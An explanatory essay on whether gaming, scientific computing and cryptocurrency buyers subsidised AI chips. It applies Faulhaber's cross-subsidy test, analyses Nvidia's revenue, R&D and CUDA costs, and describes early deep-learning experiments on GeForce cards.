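# How gaming, scientific computing and cryptocurrency mining helped pay for AI chips

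## What a chip costs, and what counts as a subsidy

The chips that train and run artificial intelligence (AI) descend from products that companies first sold mainly to people who play video games. Supercomputing centres and cryptocurrency miners bought the same chips or similar ones. Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market, now expects most of its sales to come from data centres, with total sales of up to $428 billion this year, according to Martin (2026), in *The 10 Hottest AI Chips Of 2026*.

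Whether gamers subsidised AI depends partly on history and partly on what "subsidise" means. Economists who study postal services and other public utilities have an exact test for whether one group of customers subsidises another. By that test, AI could have gained a great deal from gamers without receiving any subsidy.

### GPUs, ASICs and the companies behind them

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a chip that does many simple calculations at once. Engineers first built GPUs to draw the images in games, which requires the same arithmetic for many points of a picture. The same hardware suits neural networks, the programs behind today's AI, because they mostly repeat a few operations over large arrays of numbers. An ordinary computer's main processor (the CPU) is designed to finish each instruction quickly, while a GPU is designed to finish as many as possible over a longer period. Teaching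 material from the University of Illinois compares the GPU to a parcel company that holds some packages at the depot so it can deliver them in groups to neighbouring addresses.

An application-specific integrated circuit (ASIC) is a chip designed for one task. Google's Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), for example, is an ASIC for the array arithmetic of neural networks. The line between GPUs and ASICs has blurred. According to Grunewald and Phenicie's *How AI Chips Are Made*, Nvidia's data-centre GPUs now contain circuits for the same arithmetic, as well as features for genomics and graph analysis that a TPU lacks. An AI accelerator is any chip, GPU or ASIC, whose main purpose is to train or run neural networks.

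Nvidia and its rival AMD design GPUs, and Google and Amazon design their own ASICs, but all four send their designs to a foundry, a company that makes chips for others. *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by the research institute Epoch AI, reports that one foundry, Taiwan's TSMC, produces nearly all leading-edge AI chips. The five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips by late 2025, about half of them Nvidia's. Samsung of South Korea is both a foundry and one of the three main makers of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that sits beside the processor and feeds it data. Martindale's *Anthropic co-designing custom AI inference chips to bypass costly Nvidia GPUs* (August 2026) relayed reports that Samsung would manufacture a custom chip for Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models.

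### What the designer pays before the first sale

A chip begins as a list of requirements. Engineers turn the list into circuit logic, simulate the logic and check it for errors, then translate it into a physical layout for one process node, a generation of a foundry's manufacturing technology. Grunewald and Phenicie put the design time for a cutting-edge AI chip at a year or longer. The foundry then makes photomasks, the stencils through which light prints the circuit onto silicon. A leading-edge chip has more than 60 printed layers, and each needs its own mask, according to the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis.

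Sending a first design through the factory, or "taping out", typically costs tens of millions of dollars and takes about six months, according to a Reuters report summarised in OODA Loop's *OpenAI set to finalize first custom chip design this year*. If the first chips don't work, the company has to find the fault and tape out again.

All of this is a fixed cost, which the company pays once whether it sells a thousand chips or ten million. Estimates of its size vary widely, partly because they measure different things. The consultancy International Business Strategies (IBS) put the design of a fairly large chip on a 2-nanometre process at $725 million, including $314 million for software and $154 million for verification. That is probably too high for most companies. Shilov argues in *Firm Estimates a 2nm Chip Now Costs $725 Million to Design* that IBS assumes a company has no existing designs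 to reuse, whereas start-ups license what they can and large firms already own working circuits and code. The rise in cost on newer processes is clearer than the exact amounts. A design on the older 28-nanometre process cost about $40 million, and one at 3 nanometres roughly ten times as much, according to ETNews' *Increase in costs for smaller micro-processes*, which also treats the IBS figures as maximums.

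Industry experts told Reuters that a single version of a custom AI chip could cost as much as $500 million, and that the supporting software and hardware might double that cost, according to Kowatek's *OpenAI's secret weapon against Nvidia dependence takes shape*. A whole product generation costs far more. TweakTown's *NVIDIA spent $10 billion on developing its next-generation Blackwell GPU* reported a 2024 television interview in which Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the research and development budget for Blackwell, the company's next family of chips, was "probably something like $10 billion".

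### Average cost

If *F* is the fixed cost, *Q* the number of chips sold and *c* the cost of making one more, then

average cost per chip = *F*/*Q* + *c*

*F* is the cost of the design work, the software, the masks and any failed first attempts, and *c* is the cost of everything the designer has to buy again for each chip. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA's B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* breaks down *c* for Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip: $2,900 for memory, $1,100 for packaging (joining processor and memory into one unit), about $1,000 for units that fail during packaging, $900 for the processor silicon, and the rest for circuit boards, power parts, assembly and testing. The estimate leaves out research and development, so it covers only *c*. The chip sells for $30,000 to $40,000.

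Epoch AI's model assumes shipments of 4.5 to 5 million Blackwell units. Spread over that many, the $10 billion fixed cost comes to between $2,000 and $2,200 a chip, about a third of what it costs to make one. The arithmetic is rough, since Huang gave a loose figure for a whole generation. Most of the cost of a chip comes before the first sale only if the production run is short. With these numbers, *F*/*Q* exceeds *c* until Nvidia has sold about 1.6 million chips. If a chip were sold only to a small group of buyers, as AI researchers once were, most of its cost would be fixed.

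The foundry charges the designer by the wafer, the disc of silicon on which it prints many chips at once, so the cost per chip is the wafer price divided by the number of chips that work. For a recent Apple phone processor, Tom's Hardware calculates 586 chips to a wafer, which gives about $34 each if every chip works and $40 if 85% do. The wafer price also has to cover the factory, and IBS expects a 2-nanometre factory to cost $28 billion. Part of *c*, Nvidia's unit cost, therefore covers TSMC's fixed cost, which TSMC spreads over chips for phones, laptops, game cards and AI.

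### The subsidy test

In 1975 the economist Gerald Faulhaber published "Cross-Subsidization: Pricing in Public Enterprises", which defined when one group of customers subsidises another. His definition uses two costs. The stand-alone cost is what it would cost to serve one group alone. The incremental cost is the extra cost of adding that group when the company already serves the others. Where products share designs or equipment, the incremental cost is lower than the stand-alone cost, sometimes much lower.

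Faulhaber treated customers as players in a cooperative game, each free to leave and get its own supplier. *Approaches To Public Utility Pricing*, a study of Indian postal rates, explains the reasoning. The company must break even, so revenue from all groups together equals total cost. No group or combination of groups can pay more than its stand-alone cost, since it would then do better to leave. Subtracting the second condition from the first shows that the remaining customers must pay at least their own incremental cost. Prices that meet these conditions are subsidy-free. A cross-subsidy in the strict sense exists when one group pays less than its incremental cost and another makes up the difference.

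According to the ACCC, Australia's competition regulator, the stand-alone test identifies who gives a subsidy and the incremental test identifies who receives one. The tests give matching answers only if the seller earns no more than a normal profit. *Subsidy-Free Pricing*, from the Regulation Body of Knowledge, an online reference for utility regulators, includes this condition in its definition. Nvidia earns far more than a normal profit, and its overall gross margin has been about 73%. Gamers could therefore pay Nvidia more than their stand-alone cost, and all of the excess could go to shareholders rather than AI buyers. To find a subsidy to AI, one has to check whether AI buyers covered their own incremental cost.

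Thirty years later, Faulhaber (2005) wrote in *Cross-Subsidy Analysis with More Than Two Services* that people had often misunderstood and misapplied both tests.

### An invented example

Suppose a chip costs $1 billion to design. Gamers will buy 10 million cards. AI buyers want 100,000, and adapting the chip for them costs $50 million. For now, this example ignores the cost of making each card.

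| Who pays for the design | Total | Cards | Design cost per card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamers alone | $1 billion | 10 million | $100 |
| AI buyers alone | $1 billion | 100,000 | $10,000 |
| AI buyers, adaptation only | $50 million | 100,000 | $500 |

Serving the AI buyers alone would cost $10,000 a card (their stand-alone cost), but serving them alongside gamers adds only $500 a card (their incremental cost). If the AI buyers pay that $500, gamers pay the same $100 they would have paid without AI. There is then no cross-subsidy, even though the AI buyers pay one-twentieth of what the cards would have cost them without gamers.

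Any price between $500 and $10,000 passes the test. At $5,000 a card, AI buyers contribute $500 million, the gamers' share of the design falls to $55 a card, and both groups are better off than they would be alone. The shared design costs $1.05 billion, while separate designs would cost $2 billion, so sharing saves $950 million. The test does not determine how that saving is divided, and a seller with market power may keep most of it.

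An equal split, however, fails. Dividing $1.05 billion evenly over 10.1 million cards gives about $104 each. The AI buyers would then pay only $10.4 million towards an adaptation that cost $50 million, and gamers would cover the remaining $39.6 million. That is a subsidy in the strict sense, even though it adds only about $4 to the price of each gamer's card.

Suppose a third group, supercomputing centres, wants exactly the same adapted card as the AI buyers. Once the company serves the centres, serving AI buyers too adds no design cost, and vice versa, so either group would pass the incremental test on its own by paying a dollar. Together they still have to cover $50 million, which is why the test applies to every combination of groups.

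If each AI card also costs $6,400 to make, as a B200 does, the full cost per card is $16,400 when AI buyers pay for the whole design and $6,900 when they pay only for the adaptation. Including manufacturing reduces the ratio between the two from twenty to a little over two. If AI buyers want 5 million cards instead of 100,000, the whole design costs them $200 a card and the adaptation costs $10. The saving is then $190 on a card that costs $6,400 to make, so sharing a design with gamers saves AI buyers a large share of the cost per card only when they want relatively few cards.

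The stand-alone figure is the weakest part of any such calculation because it is hypothetical. The example assumes that AI buyers on their own would have needed the same $1 billion design, but they might have managed with a simpler ASIC that left out the graphics. Stand-alone design is also getting quicker. OpenAI reported that Jalapeño, a chip it developed with Broadcom purely for AI, went from initial design to tape-out in nine months, with OpenAI's own models speeding up part of the work.

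### Scarce chips now, cheaper chips later

Gamers help pay for AI chips, but they also compete with AI buyers for the same chips. A foundry cannot add much capacity within a few months, so when the two groups want more chips than it can make, the price rises until some buyers give up. In the short run, then, demand from another industry makes AI hardware more expensive.

Demand for AI chips in turn pushed up prices in the phone, car and game console industries in 2025, because the companies that make HBM for AI chips also make the memory those industries use, according to Epoch AI. AI chips are also more exposed to higher prices for memory than for any other component, since memory's share of their component costs rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025, according to Epoch AI's figures.

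Over several years the same demand can lower costs. More buyers mean the cost of each design is spread over a larger *Q*, and steady orders give a foundry a reason to build the next factory. Manufacturers also tend to get better at production as they make more. These savings are not guaranteed, because a company that profits from a shortage may spend the money on something else. The subsidy test would not detect them either. If game cards help pay for a TSMC factory that later makes Google's chips, AI gains from a spillover, a benefit that spending in one industry brings to another, even though gamers and Google never appear as customers in the same designer's accounts.

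### Cheaper and earlier

Other buyers could have made AI chips cheaper without making them available earlier, or the reverse. They made the chips cheaper if, at a given date, the same computing would have cost more without those buyers.

If each AI buyer of the invented chip will pay up to $3,000 towards its design, and gamers already pay for the basic chip, a company can recover the $50 million adaptation cost from about 17,000 AI buyers. Without gamers, it has to recover $1 billion, which takes about 333,000 buyers. If the number of AI buyers doubles every year, it reaches the second figure a little over four years after the first. During those four years, the chip exists only because of gamers. Once there are millions of AI buyers, the saving per card is small enough to ignore, but gamers have still let AI buyers use the chip about four years earlier.

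If the first 100,000 AI buyers had instead each been willing to pay $12,000 towards the design, they could have covered the full $1 billion at the outset. The gamers would then have saved them money but not made the chip available any sooner.

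## Who paid for Nvidia's research and development

For most of its history Nvidia paid its chip designers out of what it earned on graphics chips (GPUs) for personal computers. Its data-centre sales first became large enough to cover its whole research and development (R&D) budget in fiscal 2021, about fourteen years after it announced CUDA, the software platform that lets programmers run general calculations on its GPUs. Nvidia's fiscal year ends in late January, so fiscal 2021 covers most of 2020.

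### Revenue and R&D since fiscal 2007

The table gives figures from Nvidia's annual filings and earnings releases for selected fiscal years, in billions of dollars. Gross margin is the percentage of revenue left after Nvidia pays to make and test its products. The last column is a rough data-centre gross profit (data-centre revenue multiplied by gross margin) divided by R&D spending.

| Fiscal year | Total revenue | Gaming | Data centre | R&D | Gross margin | Data-centre gross profit as a share of R&D |
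|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 3.07 | 1.71* | – | 0.55 | 42.4% | – |
| 2008 | 4.10 | 2.52* | – | 0.69 | 45.6% | – |
| 2009 | 3.42 | 1.91* | – | 0.86 | 34.3% | – |
| 2010 | 3.33 | 1.76* | – | 0.91 | 35.4% | – |
| 2011 | 3.54 | 2.52* | – | 0.85 | 39.8% | – |
| 2015 | 4.68 | 2.06 | 0.32 | 1.36 | 55.5% | 13% |
| 2016 | 5.01 | 2.82 | 0.34 | 1.33 | 56.1% | 14% |
| 2017 | 6.91 | 4.06 | 0.83 | 1.46 | 58.8% | 33% |
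| 2018 | 9.71 | 5.51 | 1.93 | 1.80 | 59.9% | 64% |
| 2019 | 11.72 | 6.25 | 2.93 | 2.38 | 61.2% | 76% |
| 2020 | 10.92 | 5.52 | 2.98 | 2.83 | 62.0% | 65% |
| 2021 | 16.68 | 7.76 | 6.70 | 3.92 | 62.3% | 106% |
| 2022 | 26.91 | 12.46 | 10.61 | 5.27 | 64.9% | 131% |
| 2023 | 26.97 | 9.07 | 15.01 | 7.34 | 56.9% | 116% |
| 2024 | 60.92 | 10.45 | 47.53 | 8.68 | 72.7% | 398% |
| 2025 | 130.50 | 11.35 | 115.19 | 12.91 | 75.0% | 669% |

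The starred figures are for a division that Nvidia called its GPU business. According to Nvidia's *Segment Information*, a note to its accounts, the division consisted mainly of GeForce chips for desktop and laptop computers, plus memory. Some people who bought those computers never played demanding games. Quadro cards for designers and Tesla cards for scientific computing formed a second division, professional solutions, so the accounts for those years contain no separate data-centre figure. In fiscal 2011 Nvidia also moved its motherboard chips into the GPU business. Nvidia (2011) restated the division's fiscal 2010 revenue as $2.66 billion, up from $1.76 billion in the previous year's filing.

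Nvidia later began to report revenue by market. In *NVIDIA Announces Earnings for Q1 FY 2018* (2017), the technology site AnandTech noted that data centres had become Nvidia's second-largest business, although the company had not discussed data-centre revenue two years earlier. The gaming figures from this period include cards that cryptocurrency miners bought.

Nvidia stopped publishing a separate gaming revenue figure in the first quarter of fiscal 2027, which ended in April 2026. It now divides its revenue between Data Center and Edge Computing. It defines Edge Computing as "devices for agentic and physical AI", including PCs, game consoles, workstations, mobile-network base stations, robots and cars. Our World in Data's *NVIDIA's quarterly revenue by market segment* (2026) compared the eight quarters that Nvidia has published both ways and found that Edge Computing equalled the sum of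 four old categories: gaming, professional visualisation, automotive, and a remainder called "OEM & Other".

Edge Computing revenue was $15.3 billion in fiscal 2025, including $11.35 billion from gaming. Treating the new category as gaming would overstate that year's gaming revenue by about 35%. The category grew to $22.2 billion in fiscal 2026. From April 2026 onwards, nobody outside the company can tell how much of its growth came from games.

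### When data-centre sales could cover the research

In fiscal 2017, the first year in which deep learning visibly affected Nvidia's accounts, the data-centre business brought in $830 million and gaming about $4.1 billion, according to Nvidia's *Annual Review* (2017). If both businesses earned the company's average gross margin of 58.8%, data-centre sales left about $488 million after production costs and gaming sales nearly $2.4 billion. Nvidia spent $1,463 million on R&D that year, so data-centre customers could have paid for a third of it, while gaming customers could have paid for all of it with more than $900 million to spare.

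The average margin probably understates what Nvidia earned on data-centre products, which AnandTech thought were very likely among its most profitable. But even if the chips had cost nothing to make, data-centre revenue of $830 million would have covered only 57% of the research budget in fiscal 2017. To cover the whole budget in the next three years, data-centre products would have needed margins of 93% in fiscal 2018, 81% in fiscal 2019 and 95% in fiscal 2020. Fiscal 2019 is the earliest year in which they might conceivably have done so, and the margin needed was still 20 points above the company's average.

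In fiscal 2021 Nvidia's data-centre revenue more than doubled to $6.7 billion. At the company's average gross margin, that left $4.17 billion, more than the $3.92 billion Nvidia spent on R&D. A margin of 59% would have been enough to cover that spending. Part of the increase in revenue came from Mellanox, a maker of data-centre networking equipment that Nvidia bought in April 2020. Mellanox supplied 10% of Nvidia's total revenue that year, according to Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Fourth Quarter and Fiscal 2021 Results*. Nvidia counted most of this as data-centre revenue, which makes comparisons with the year before tricky, as AnandTech warned in *NVIDIA Closes Out Q4 & FY2021 With Another Round of Record Earnings*.

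Without Mellanox's revenue of roughly $1.67 billion, data-centre revenue was about $5.03 billion and the gross profit on it was $3.13 billion, or 80% of R&D spending. That percentage is too low, because the R&D figure still includes the cost of Mellanox's engineers. The purchase also lowered the gross margin used in this calculation, because Nvidia deducted $425 million of acquisition-related costs from gross profit. Excluding those costs and a few smaller items, the margin was 65.6%, which raises the share of R&D covered without Mellanox to 84%.

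The quarter that ended on 26 April 2020 is a better test, because the purchase closed the next day. Nvidia (2021) reported data-centre revenue of $2.05 billion for the same quarter a year later, up 79%, which puts the earlier figure at about $1.15 billion. The gross margin in the 2020 quarter was 65%, and R&D spending was $735 million according to Nvidia's quarterly filing (2021). At that margin, data-centre gross profit comes to about $745 million, almost exactly what Nvidia spent on R&D.

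Mellanox may have brought forward the point when data-centre revenue first covered R&D, though probably by months rather than years. In fiscal 2022, Nvidia could have lost $2.5 billion of data-centre revenue and the rest would still have covered R&D.

Gross profit has to cover sales staff and administration as well as research. Nvidia's operating expenses totalled $5.86 billion in fiscal 2021, and data-centre gross profit was 71% of that. A company that sold only the data-centre products but kept all of Nvidia's staff would still have lost money.

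### What the gaming and data-centre chips had in common

But such a company would not have needed all of Nvidia's staff. The number it would have needed depends on which parts of the work applied to both kinds of chip.

The largest shared item was the architecture, the plan that sets which instructions a chip can carry out and how its calculating units, caches and schedulers fit together. Nvidia told investors in its filing for fiscal 2017 that both its product segments, GPUs and its Tegra chips for cars and handheld devices, used "a single underlying architecture". With a common architecture, one compiler, the program that translates a programmer's code into the chip's instructions, can serve every product with small adjustments. Much of the driver, the software that an operating system uses to control the chip, can also be shared. Engineers can design and check a circuit such as a multiplier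 once, then place copies of it in several chips.

Other projects each served only one group. For gamers, Nvidia wrote GameWorks, a library of special effects, and GeForce Experience, an application that adjusts a game's settings to the player's computer. More than 80 million people had downloaded GeForce Experience. For data centres, Nvidia wrote cuDNN, a library of routines for neural networks, and developed NVLink, a fast connection between GPUs. It also built complete machines such as the DGX-1, a computer for deep learning. The same R&D total covered all of this work and self-driving software as well.

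Until 2016 Nvidia usually used the same finished chips in its gaming and data-centre products too. In late 2015 it introduced two accelerators for deep learning in large data centres, the Tesla M40 and M4 (Nvidia, 2016). Both used chips that Nvidia was already selling in GeForce cards, so the extra design cost was little more than that of a different circuit board, some software and more testing. In the terms of Faulhaber's test, their incremental cost was tiny compared with their stand-alone cost.

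With the next generation, Pascal, in 2016, Nvidia split its data-centre and gaming lines at the top of the range. The data-centre chip, GP100, measured about 610 square millimetres. GP104, used in the GeForce GTX 1080, measured 314. GP100 ran 64-bit arithmetic (FP64), which scientific simulations need, at half the speed of 32-bit arithmetic, while GP104 ran it at one thirty-second. GP100 also had smaller groups of calculating units, NVLink connections and HBM beside the chip, where the gaming card had ordinary graphics memory. It needed its own layout, masks and production runs. Nvidia never sold GP100 in a GeForce card, so gamers' orders did not help spread those costs.

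Buyers of GP100 nevertheless benefited from an instruction set, a compiler and many circuits that the gaming chips also used. Nvidia also sold the chip to engineers in a Quadro workstation card (Nvidia, 2017). The lower-end Tesla P40 and P4, which Nvidia sold for running trained neural networks, still used the same Pascal chips as its gaming cards.

No public document divides the Pascal budget between shared and separate work. That split greatly affects the estimate of when a standalone data-centre business could have paid for its own R&D. If the business had needed only half of Nvidia's R&D each year, its gross profit would have covered the cost in fiscal 2018, three years earlier than the calculation using all of Nvidia's R&D suggests.

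### What CUDA cost

CUDA, which had roots in university research, raised Nvidia's costs in two ways. Writing the compiler and libraries was a fixed cost. CUDA also needed extra circuits, which made each chip larger and therefore more expensive. Because Nvidia built CUDA into every GeForce chip, it paid for those circuits on every card, whether or not the owner ever ran a CUDA program. A game in 2006 mainly needed a chip that could read surface patterns and write coloured pixels. General programs also need to write results anywhere in memory and pass data between many small calculations running in parallel. The GeForce 8 series, the first to run CUDA, had hardware for both.

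Jensen Huang told the podcast host Lex Fridman in 2026 that Nvidia put CUDA into its GeForce chips because programmers write for machines that many people own. Nvidia was already selling millions of GeForce chips a year, so including CUDA in all of them would give every student and researcher with a gaming PC a machine to program. Nvidia would also visit universities, write textbooks and teach classes. It hoped to sell the same technology later in workstations and supercomputers, where it could charge more.

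In Fridman's *Transcript for Jensen Huang*, Huang says that CUDA raised Nvidia's costs by 50% when "we were a 35% gross margin company", and that it consumed all of the company's gross profit. He says Nvidia's market value fell from between $6 billion and $8 billion to about $1.5 billion. The cost and margin figures are consistent with the lost profit, since a card that sells for $100 at a 35% margin costs $65 to make, and a 50% increase raises that to $97.50, leaving only $2.50.

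Nvidia's accounts from the period don't fit this story well. After the first CUDA cards came out, the company's gross margin rose from 42.4% in fiscal 2007 to 45.6% in fiscal 2008, then a company record. Nvidia's *FY2008 Annual Report on Form 10-K* (2008) attributes part of the improvement to the GeForce 8 series, which generally earned higher margins than earlier generations.

The margin fell a year later, by 11.3 points to 34.3%. In Nvidia's *Fiscal Year 2010 Form 10-K* (2010), management attributed about 6 of those points to defects in some of its laptop chips, which were unrelated to CUDA. The chips had a weak combination of silicon and packaging material and were failing in customers' machines, so Nvidia set aside $196 million for repairs and replacements. It also wrote off about $50 million more unsold stock than the year before, which accounts for another 1.5 points. Management attributed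 the rest mainly to falling prices, as competition increased and buyers moved towards laptops and cheaper products.

Nvidia's gross margin then recovered while every card still included CUDA. In the quarter to May 2010, the company made a gross profit of $456 million on revenue of $1.0 billion, according to its *Q1'11 Form 10Q* (2010). This 45.6% margin was the same as in the record year before margins fell. By the end of fiscal 2011, the defective laptop chips had cost Nvidia $475.9 million in total.

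A 50% increase in production costs across the whole business is hard to believe. In fiscal 2008, Nvidia's production costs were 54.4% of revenue. If CUDA had raised them by half, they would otherwise have been about 36%, and the gross margin would have been close to 64%, a level that Nvidia did not reach over a full year until fiscal 2022. Huang may have been remembering the increase for one chip, or combining several bad years into one. The 35% margin matches fiscal 2009 and 2010, after the defect, better than 2006. CUDA may still have been expensive. Margins might have been higher without it, and some of the damage that Nvidia attributed to competition could have come from CUDA indirectly, since a rival with smaller chips can afford to cut prices further.

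The market value in Huang's account also seems too low. A value of $1.5 billion would have been less than the $1.81 billion of cash and securities Nvidia held in January 2008. Nvidia's shares fell steeply that year, but so did most others during the financial crisis.

Huang told Fridman that the board needed persuading and that managers knew margins would be "crushed". Several groups of shareholders sued in the autumn of 2008, but their lawsuits concerned the failing laptop chips.

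CUDA's development cost is even harder to isolate. Nvidia's R&D spending rose from $357 million in fiscal 2006 to $909 million in fiscal 2010, or from 15% to 27% of revenue. The company added about 1,000 people to its research departments in fiscal 2007 and another 600 the following year. But it was also developing the Tegra chips for phones at that time, and Huang's 2011 letter to shareholders described parallel and mobile processors as twin bets of the previous five years. Accounting changes also inflated the totals. In fiscal 2010, for example, $90.5 million of the R&D figure came from buying back employees' stock options.

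### Gamers or shareholders

According to Huang, gamers would pay only a certain price for a card, whatever it cost Nvidia to make. If he is right, CUDA reduced Nvidia's profit on each card rather than raising its price. Shareholders therefore bore the cost of CUDA, although the revenue came from gamers.

The accounts for the two worst years support this reading. Assuming the GPU business earned the company's average gross margin in fiscal 2010, its gross profit was about $620 million, roughly two-thirds of R&D spending. Workstation cards, motherboard chips and royalties had to cover the rest, but they fell slightly short after sales and administrative costs. Nvidia made net losses of $30 million in fiscal 2009 and $68 million in fiscal 2010. Huang recalled that the company could not afford CUDA at the time, but it was never short of cash. Its operations generated $249 million and $488 million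 in those two years, and in the first it spent $424 million buying back its own shares while still funding research.

Even so, CUDA comes closer than anything else in Nvidia's accounts to a cross-subsidy in Faulhaber's strict sense. The extra circuits were mostly for people who used the chips for computation rather than games, so their cost in every GeForce card is part of the incremental cost of serving those people. The GPU business spent roughly $1.37 billion on production in fiscal 2008, if its margin matched the company's. If CUDA added only 5% to the cost of each chip, the circuits cost about $65 million that year; if it added 50%, Huang's figure, they cost more than $450 million. By comparison, the whole professional division, most of whose customers were designers using Quadro, earned a gross profit of about $270 million.

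Tesla, the part of the division that sold cards for calculation, had only just started, so its customers probably did not cover even the lower sum. People who bought cheap GeForce cards to run scientific programs contributed only the usual profit on a game card.

Gamers got some of the benefit, because later games used CUDA to simulate cloth, smoke and debris, so the cost of developing it can't be assigned only to gamers or only to CUDA's other users. Most of the early beneficiaries were scientists, since hardly anyone was training neural networks on GPUs in 2008. Nvidia's early losses on CUDA were also an investment in later profits, and over twenty years buyers of CUDA hardware have repaid the cost many times over.

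### Other payers

Revenue shares cannot establish who paid for a shared design, because its cost can be divided in more than one way. Data-centre sales were 12% of Nvidia's revenue in fiscal 2017, so dividing R&D in proportion to revenue would assign them about $176 million of it. Their gross profit of $488 million would cover that share almost three times, but only a third of the full R&D budget. The data-centre business therefore could not have paid for all of Nvidia's R&D that year, but this does not prove that gamers subsidised it. Proving that would require the data-centre business's incremental cost, which Nvidia has never published.

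Only some of the data-centre revenue came from AI. In its fiscal 2017 filing, Nvidia also included scientific computing and GRID, a product that lets office workers run graphics programs on a distant server. If half of the $830 million came from AI, AI buyers could have paid for one-sixth of the research. Supercomputers had been part of the business from the start. More than 7,000 Tesla GPUs powered China's Tianhe-1A, the fastest computer in the world when Huang wrote to shareholders in 2011. Sales of the professional division grew by 60% that year, partly because of Tesla.

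Film studios, car designers and architects contributed more than AI did for a long time. In fiscal 2009, the professional division accounted for a fifth of Nvidia's revenue. In the first quarter of fiscal 2017, professional visualisation brought in $189 million and the data centre business $143 million. By the fourth quarter, the data centre business had moved ahead, with $296 million to professional visualisation's $225 million, according to AnandTech's *NVIDIA Reports Q4 2017 And Fiscal 2017 Results*.

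Payments from Intel also helped cover Nvidia's expenses, even though Intel was its main competitor in data-centre processors. In January 2011 the two companies settled their legal disputes and licensed each other's patents, and Intel agreed to pay Nvidia $1.5 billion over six years. The instalments due in January 2015 and January 2016 were $200 million each, slightly more than Nvidia's gross profit from data-centre customers in those fiscal years, which was about $176 million and $190 million.

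Annual comparisons also leave out the work that Nvidia had already paid for. Between its founding in 1993 and early 2017, it spent over $13 billion on R&D. Its data-centre gross profits for fiscal 2015 to 2017 totalled about $850 million, less than 7% of that, although including sales of Tesla cards in earlier years would raise the figure somewhat. A newcomer that wanted to sell AI chips in 2016 would have needed a mature compiler, tested circuits and engineers who had built several generations of parallel chips, all of which Nvidia had acquired while selling mostly to customers outside AI. The newcomer would not have had to repeat all $13 billion of spending, because much of it had gone into products that were already obsolete.

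### Nvidia's accounts in late 2026

Since fiscal 2023, gaming has not earned enough to pay for Nvidia's R&D on its own. Gaming's gross profit that year was about $5.2 billion, again assuming the average margin, while R&D cost $7.3 billion. If gamers and AI buyers still share designs, AI buyers now pay most of the cost.

In the quarter to 25 October 2026, data centres brought in $107.6 billion, or 93% of Nvidia's $115.8 billion in revenue. That was about 130 times its data-centre revenue for all of fiscal 2017. At a gross margin of 74.8%, the quarter's data-centre revenue left roughly $80 billion after the cost of sales, while all operating expenses, including R&D, came to $9.2 billion. Nvidia returned three times its operating expenses to shareholders through dividends and share purchases.

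The other $8.2 billion came from PCs, consoles, workstations, robots and cars. At the same margin, those sales would leave about $6.1 billion, enough to cover two-thirds of the quarter's operating expenses.

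## Game cards as the first deep-learning hardware

Between 2009 and 2013, several small research groups trained neural networks on Nvidia's GeForce gaming cards. Their results helped start the boom in deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers. Nvidia had not designed the cards for this work. In earlier decades, other companies had designed chips specifically for neural networks but failed to find a lasting market.

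### The arithmetic of pictures and networks

A game stores an object as a list of points. To turn or stretch the object on the screen, the GPU multiplies the coordinates of every point by the same small table of numbers, called a matrix. A layer of a neural network treats its inputs in the same way. Its matrix contains weights, the numbers that the network adjusts as it learns. A small example:

```
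| 2  1 |     | 4  5 |     | 14  17 |
| 1  3 |  ×  | 6  7 |  =  | 22  26 |
```

Each entry in the result combines a row of the first matrix with a column of the second, so 14 is 2 × 4 + 1 × 6. In a game, the columns of the second matrix could be two corners of a shape, at (4, 6) and (5, 7). Multiplying by the first matrix stretches and slants the shape, moving those corners to (14, 22) and (17, 26). In a neural network, the same columns could be two photographs of two pixels each, and the rows of the first matrix could be the weights of two artificial neurons.

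The example takes eight multiplications and four additions. None of the four answers depends on another, so four calculating units could calculate them at the same time. In a tutorial for machine-learning researchers, Nvidia's chief scientist, Dally (2015), pointed out that all the multiplications within a layer are independent in this way, and that only the layers have to be calculated in order. *Debunking the 100X GPU vs. CPU Myth* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2010) says the pixels of a game picture are similarly independent. While data for one pixel is being fetched from memory, the GPU works on another.

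Drawing game graphics and running neural networks both need fast memory. Multiplying two matrices with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns takes a billion multiplications but only two million input numbers, so the chip uses each number a thousand times. But a network that processes one picture at a time uses each weight once before fetching the next, so memory speed limits how fast it runs. Game cards had fast memory because a GPU constantly reads surface patterns as it draws.

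### The first experiments

Until Nvidia released CUDA in 2007, researchers who wanted to run a neural network on a GPU had to rewrite it as a series of drawing operations. A few groups did this in 2005, with modest gains in speed.

In *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors* (2009), Raina, Madhavan and Ng trained deep belief networks on a GeForce GTX 280, a gaming card with 240 small cores and 1 GB of memory. These networks learn patterns from unlabelled data one layer at a time. The networks in the earlier papers they looked at had between 1.6 million and 3.8 million weights, and they wanted to train networks with 100 million.

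Copying data between the computer's main memory and the card took longer than the arithmetic, so the researchers kept all the weights on the card and sent the training pictures over in large batches. The GPU was then 12 to 72 times as fast as a dual-core CPU, with the biggest gains on the biggest networks. The GPU trained a network with 45 million weights on a million examples in 29 minutes, while the CPU needed more than a day. On another design, which used many small matrices instead of a few large ones, the GPU was only about 10 times as fast. Training time for a four-layer network with about 100 million weights fell from several weeks to around a day.

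A group in Switzerland used the same model of card to read handwritten digits. In *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010) trained a plain network with back-propagation, a decades-old method that uses each error to calculate how to change every weight. Their best network had 12.1 million weights and misread 35 of 10,000 test digits, an error rate of 0.35%. The previous record was 0.39%, which another group had set with a more complicated method.

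The GPU ran back-propagation 40 times as fast as a CPU. Training the best network took 114.5 hours, which would have been about six months at CPU speed. The program performed up to 5 billion weight updates per second. Each update read one four-byte number and wrote another, so at that rate the card had to move at least 40 gigabytes per second. The same group's *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs* (2011) reported a speed-up of more than 50 times.

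Lee and colleagues at Intel, the leading maker of CPUs, thought the reported GPU speedups were inflated. They carefully tuned programs for both kinds of chip and found that the GTX 280 was on average only 2.5 times as fast as an Intel Core i7. Intel had an obvious interest in that result, and the average covered 14 tasks, including sorting and database searches as well as matrix multiplication. Still, many published comparisons did compare a well-tuned GPU program with a poorly tuned CPU one.

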